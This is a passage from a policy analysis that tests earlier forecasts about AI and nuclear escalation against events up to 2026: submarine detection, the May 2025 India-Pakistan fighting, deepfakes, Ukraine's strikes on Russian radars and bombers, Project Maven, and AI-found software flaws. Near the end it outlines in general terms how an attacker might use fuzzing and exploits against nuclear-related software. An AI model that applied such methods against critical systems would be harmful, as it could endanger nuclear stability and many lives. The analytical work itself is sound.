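Even the safest nuclear powers would share this insecurity if AI could find their missile submarines. Boulanin thought this would require major advances in power supply, communications and sensors, and he set out both sides of the debate. David Hambling, a technology writer, had argued in 2016 that swarms of cheap uncrewed vehicles would make it impossible for submarines to hide. Jonathan Gates replied the same year that few of the vehicles' sensors could detect a deeply submerged submarine, that those few had a short range, and that the patrol areas were vast.

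Researchers at the Australian National University made a stronger case for detection in 2020. They judged it at least likely that the oceans would become "transparent" by the 2050s, because many kinds of sensor were improving at once and a submarine would have to hide from all of them. AI can help detect submarines by finding faint patterns across thousands of noisy readings that no human team could compare.

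But it cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so navies rely mainly on sound, and the quietest submarines make little more noise than the sea around them. A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a magnetic detector must be eight times as sensitive to double its range.

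Range matters so much because the area a sensor covers grows with the square of its range. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 5 million square kilometers of ocean. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometers covers π × 5², or about 79 square kilometers, so an attacker would need about 64,000 sensors to watch the whole area at once. If better software and hardware raised the range to 50 kilometers, about 640 would be enough. Hambling's argument, which looks hopeless at 5 kilometers, becomes plausible at 50. Real sensors would also have to overlap, survive, stay powered and transmit their detections, which is slow and difficult from deep water.

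An attacker planning a disarming strike must find every submarine at about the same time. If it had a 90% chance of tracking each of eight submarines independently, it would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of tracking them all. Britain usually has only one submarine on patrol, so the chance would be 90%. A modest improvement in detection would therefore threaten small fleets long before it threatened the American one.

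Geography makes the difference larger. Boulanin accepted that uncrewed vehicles could form a barrier at narrow passages and outside an enemy's ports. Chinese experts told Saalman that China's submarines were already vulnerable because they were noisy and the South China Sea is shallow. China can reduce the risk with missiles that reach their targets from home waters. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile, thought to be a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. From waters near China, a missile with that range could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. The Pentagon believes that China has already replaced the JL-2 on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3.

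Boulanin's judgment still looks sound for quiet submarines in the open ocean. The United States, Britain and France are all building new missile submarines meant to serve for decades, which suggests that their navies don't expect to lose the ability to hide them soon. But a navy that had learned to track such submarines would keep it secret, so the judgment isn't certain.

### Fear of AI, or fear of missile defense and precision weapons

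Russia, China and North Korea may instead have acted because they feared American missile defenses and precision weapons, with or without AI, which is a simpler explanation than Horowitz's. Zhang makes this case for China. In his account, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, worried that a small force could not survive an American strike and then get past American defenses, and decided the size of the new arsenal during the military reforms of 2015–16.

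The dates fit the simpler explanation better. China made its main decision before machine learning had much of a role in any military. A Russian television report revealed Poseidon in 2015, and North Korea says it began work on Haeil in 2012. The simpler explanation also explains more than Horowitz's does, above all the growth of China's arsenal from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now. A state that fears losing its leaders needs faster warning or a reliable standing order, but one that expects to lose many of its missiles on the ground and others to interceptors needs hundreds more warheads.

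Missile defense and precision weapons may not fully explain China's actions either. Cheng lists other possible explanations, including a war over Taiwan, a wish for great-power status and reduced internal debate under Xi, and concludes that outsiders still do not know Xi's reasons.

Horowitz did better at predicting which states would pursue uncrewed nuclear weapons. He considered the two countries that have announced tests of such weapons less secure than the United States, which has kept its crews. But this is a small sample, and he already knew about Poseidon when he wrote. China, which has good reason to feel less secure than the United States, has announced no such weapon. His account of launch on warning fits less well, since the United States, the most secure of these states, has long kept the option to launch its silo-based missiles before an attack lands. Any state that relies on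 silos has a reason to launch early because they cannot be moved.

The simpler explanation better accounts for why these governments acted, on the evidence so far, and Horowitz's is a useful guide to the kinds of weapons and orders that attract insecure states. His claim about conventional war at machine speed remains untested in all three countries. The two explanations may become harder to separate, because AI that tracks mobile missiles would make precision weapons more dangerous. The clearest test would be if Washington limited its missile defenses and long-range precision weapons while its military AI kept improving. If Zhang is right, China's buildup would then slow, whereas if Horowitz is right, China would keep shortening the time it takes to launch.

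## Conventional AI, cyberattack and false information in crises between nuclear powers

The fear of defeat at machine speed that Horowitz described can arise even if no one puts AI into a nuclear weapon. In Boulanin's volume, he suggested that conventional uses of AI might raise the risk of nuclear escalation more than any other military use. He qualified this by saying that fear of hackers might make militaries reluctant to rely on autonomous weapons at all.

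Sauer also worried about conventional weapons, though he did not rank them above other dangers. To attack a target, a military has to find, fix, track, select and engage it, then assess the result. Whoever completes this cycle faster has an advantage, so when one military automates it, rivals do too. The nuclear danger comes from entanglement, the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces, which may share bases, satellites or communications. Sauer's examples were Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship that might trail missile submarines, and drone swarms that could search for mobile missile launchers. A state that saw such weapons closing in on its deterrent might feel it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

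Sauer also feared that opposing algorithms would react to each other too quickly for people to step in. Kritika Roy of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, writing in Topychkanov's volume, compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs interacted unexpectedly and the US stock market briefly lost about $1 trillion. Unlike a missile strike, the crash could be partly undone. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, and the exchanges canceled some of the trades.

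Testing Horowitz's argument would require a nuclear power to be losing a fast conventional war. Testing Sauer's requires only a conventional attack on forces or sensors that a nuclear deterrent depends on, and there have been several such attacks since 2020.

### What Indian and Pakistani authors expected

Roy expected India to take many years to put machine learning and autonomy into its most critical military systems. Indian procurement avoids risk, and she thought the change would probably also need "another revolution in AI". Sanatan Kulshrestha, the retired Indian rear admiral, made the much bolder argument that swarms of small drones carrying new nanoscale explosives could do as much damage as a nuclear attack, without the radiation, and could replace tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

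On the Pakistani side, Sial warned that deepfakes (realistic video or audio forgeries made with AI) could start a crisis in South Asia or make one worse. She cited the February 2019 crisis, which followed an attack at Pulwama in Indian-administered Kashmir, as an example of manipulated information feeding escalation. She also expected Pakistan's political leaders to keep control of the launch decision, however little time they had to make it.

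Topychkanov thought it too early for AI to decide a war between the two countries. He set out an escalation ladder that runs from rivalry through "hot" warfare, such as covert operations and surgical strikes, to conventional war and nuclear use. He expected combat drones to matter most in attacks at the "hot" stage, and saw false alarms from immature sensors as a more immediate danger.

### Four days in May 2025

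On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fighting that followed lasted four days:

- On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as militant camps. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later admitted losses without giving a number.
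- On 8 and 9 May both sides sent drones across the border. India attacked Pakistani air-defense radars, and said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night.
- On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacked military sites in India. The two countries agreed that afternoon to stop.

One of the bases was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which, according to Sial, controls Pakistan's nuclear warheads. The same day, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the arsenal. The defense minister then said no meeting had taken place. The announcement may have been a signal to Washington as much as to Delhi. Senior officers on both sides later said neither country had come close to using nuclear weapons.

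President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India said the two armies had settled it directly. American officials had called both governments, and the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations had spoken by telephone. Topychkanov had listed the directors' hotline among the few confidence-building measures, steps meant to reduce mistrust, that the two countries had kept.

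In July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. His figure is plausible, because a BrahMos flies at nearly a kilometer a second and the curvature of the Earth prevents a ground radar from detecting a low-flying missile until it is about 35 kilometers away. Better software might identify the missile type sooner, but it could not extend the radar's view beyond the horizon or determine whether the warhead was nuclear. Horowitz feared decisions this rushed, and in this case the causes were the missile's speed and the short distance.

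### Drones and AI in the fighting

The best-documented autonomous weapon in the conflict was the Israeli-made Harop, which India used against the radars. The Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In Boulanin's volume, Sauer had cited its predecessor, the Harpy, as a fully autonomous weapon already in service, though with a narrow task. Both can home in on a radar's signal, which does not require machine learning. The Harop also lets an operator choose the target by camera, and India has not said how it used the weapon.

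Claims about AI in targeting came later. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian Army's information systems during the fighting, said the army had used AI tools to combine intelligence from many sensors and help identify targets. He was describing his own service's success, and India has published no data that would let outsiders check his account. Pakistan has said less about its own software than about India's weapons. In September 2025 its defense minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions against another. The use of the Harop gives his statement some basis but does not show that a machine picked the targets.

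Topychkanov's expectation about drones has held up well. Drones played a large part in the middle of the fighting, while aircraft and missiles did most of the serious damage. As far as anyone can tell from outside, Roy was right that India would be cautious with its own most critical systems. But slow development at home did not keep autonomous weapons out of the war, because India could buy one from Israel.

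Kulshrestha's forecast fared worst. If 400 drones had each carried 5 kilograms of explosive, they would have delivered 2 tonnes in total. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Kulshrestha cited a prediction that nanoscale explosives could match existing ones at as little as a hundredth of the mass, but even then the swarm would have had the force of 200 tonnes, one seventy-fifth of Hiroshima. India said that many of the Pakistani drones were probably meant to test its air defenses and gather intelligence. Ukraine showed three weeks later that a few accurate drones can do great military damage, but that is not what Kulshrestha forecast.

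### Fabricated videos

During the fighting, a deepfake showed Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. Sial had warned of something very close to this.

However, much of the false information did not require AI. Indian television channels reported that the navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, which it had not attacked. People on both sides passed off old footage and video game clips as combat. The most clearly nuclear rumor was that India had struck a weapons store under the Kirana Hills in Pakistan and released radiation. India denied hitting the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked.

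There is no public evidence that a deepfake changed a military decision in the conflict. The crisis began with a real massacre, and both governments could follow events with their own radar, pilots and satellites. In Topychkanov's volume, Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels, made a more modest prediction than Sial's, that fake images could feed public demands for retaliation and add to the pressure on leaders without being the main cause of a crisis. Her prediction fits May 2025 better. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defense staff, said that countering false stories had taken up about 15% of the armed forces' time. If he was right, this was a real burden on people who had very little time to spare.

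Boulanin described a more direct attack, in which a forged voice or video gives nuclear operators a false launch order. Nobody has reported such an attack. Launch orders normally need authentication codes, so a convincing forgery would not be enough.

### The missile India launched by mistake

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. It carried no live warhead, and nobody died when it came down near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said the missile spent 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace. India publicly admitted the accident two days later.

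India first blamed the accident on a technical malfunction during maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. It later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in. Nothing in this account involves AI, so the accident should not count as support for any of the volumes' warnings about AI.

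The stray BrahMos launch does show how little the existing agreements covered. Topychkanov lists a 2005 agreement to announce missile tests in advance and a 2007 agreement on nuclear weapon accidents, but neither has any means of verification. The 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so it does not apply to the BrahMos, which is a cruise missile. Pakistan could wait for an explanation because the two countries were at peace and only one missile had arrived. During the May 2025 conflict, a stray missile of the same type would have been nearly impossible to tell from a deliberate attack.

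### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. Satellite images showed damage to one of its two radars. A few days later a drone attacked another warning radar near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometers from Ukraine, with unclear results. These radars detect ballistic missiles, and American officials worried that Moscow would think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used the radars to follow Ukrainian military activity.

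The attack on the bombers, on 1 June 2025, was much larger. Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases, and struck four of the bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason to attack part of Russia's nuclear force, which makes this one of the clearest cases of entanglement so far.

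Ukraine's security service said that pilots had steered the drones remotely, and that some drones had switched to AI to follow a planned route when they lost their signal. If so, autonomy helped the drones get past jamming, while people planned the operation and chose the targets. Less evidence is available on AI's role in the radar strikes. In the SIPRI study *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer attribute strikes on both the bomber bases and an early-warning radar to AI-enabled drones, but they do not explain what the AI did.

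Russia responded to both attacks by conventional means. Five days after the bomber raid, it fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, and called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Even before the 2024 revision widened the conditions for nuclear use, Russia's doctrine allowed it after an attack on sites that its nuclear response depended on. The Armavir attack arguably met that description. Russia evidently does not treat the doctrine as requiring nuclear use whenever its conditions are met, and a limited conventional attack on nuclear-related forces need not lead to a nuclear reply.

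That is good evidence that such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear war, but it is much less informative about the case that worried Sauer. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to see the raid as the start of a disarming strike. Russia also still had its submarines and land-based missiles. If the United States had knocked out the same radar in a crisis, Russian leaders would have had to consider what was coming next. Russia was not facing sudden defeat either, so the raid was again not a test of Horowitz's argument.

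The number of cases is also small. Even if the radar attacks, the bomber raid and the fighting between India and Pakistan had each carried a 20% chance of nuclear use, all three would still have ended without it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

### Project Maven and software that advises commanders

The Pentagon continued Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyze drone video, with other companies after Google left. Boulanin and Sauer had both written that the project would reportedly end in 2019, citing a *New York Times* article about Google's decision, after employee protests, not to renew its contract. Sauer had described Maven as a joint project of the Pentagon and Google, which may explain the confusion.

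The program grew. In February 2024 US Central Command used its software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That May the Pentagon gave the software company Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources for commanders. The Pentagon raised the contract's limit to almost $1.3 billion a year later, and NATO bought its own version. Boulanin had been more accurate about the technology than about the program's prospects, since he expected the military to move on from video to finding links between different kinds of intelligence.

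Chernavskikh and Palayer's study focuses on software of this kind. They leave out AI in nuclear command and delivery and examine two conventional uses: decision-support software, and autonomy in weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Decision-support software may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. They argue that even a description can push leaders towards escalation, depending on what it includes and how the information is presented. They also distinguish puzzles, which AI can solve by piecing data together, from mysteries such as an enemy's intentions. For example, a system might locate every mobile launcher correctly and still be useless for judging whether the other side intends to fire.

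In 2019, Horowitz worried mainly about how fast machines would fight, and Sauer about what they could hit. Chernavskikh and Palayer give more weight to how software shapes human judgment before anyone fires, which extends the older worry about automation bias. Maven is software of this kind, and so is the AI that Indian officers described in their unverified account of the May 2025 fighting.

On weapons, Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly safe in the near term, while smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Horowitz had linked the danger to how insecure a state feels, and this vulnerability would give states with small arsenals a physical reason to feel insecure. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite no case in which decision-support software has brought a crisis closer to nuclear use, so their argument is still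 a forecast. They suggest training users to challenge the software, checking its output against other sources, and using military hotlines. Only the hotline has been publicly tested between nuclear powers, in May 2025.

### Software flaws and nuclear systems

Boulanin expected machine learning to make it easier to find "zero-day" flaws, weaknesses that the software's makers do not yet know about. An attacker might use such flaws to disable an enemy's missiles before launch. He also expected machine learning to help defenders spot unknown types of malware and suspicious network activity.

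Avin and Amadae, in the same volume, describe how such an attack might work. An attacker first searches procurement and budget records to learn what equipment the other side's nuclear forces use. It then obtains a copy of the software, or access to a working system, and looks for flaws. One method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Finally, the attacker builds a tool to exploit the flaw and sends it through other people's computers to hide its origin. AI makes each step cheaper, so a system that was safe because attacking it cost too much may become vulnerable even if nobody has changed it.

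Avin and Amadae were more worried about the systems around nuclear command than about its core, which states guard closely. For example, a communications satellite may carry both conventional and nuclear traffic and be less well protected than the core. An attacker might not know about the nuclear traffic, and the victim could interpret the intrusion as an attack on its deterrent.

Their general forecast about software has come true. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much the model had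 improved in practice at finding them, which was the subject of Boulanin's prediction. For a nuclear force, the improvement in exploiting flaws may be more dangerous, because militaries run old software that they are slow to repair, and some of its flaws are already known.

Fixing flaws also carries risks. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the US director of national intelligence had blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. If a warning center had an outage for the same reason during a crisis, its staff would have to work out quickly whether it was under attack.

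No public source shows that AI has helped anyone break into a nuclear weapon system, or that a flaw found by AI has disrupted one. Both the attacker and a state that discovered such an intrusion would have strong reasons to hide it. Disconnecting a system from outside networks makes an attack harder but does not protect against an insider or a component tampered with before delivery. Avin and Amadae wanted people with access to classified information to test these systems by attacking them. If any government has used the new models to do so, it has not published the results.
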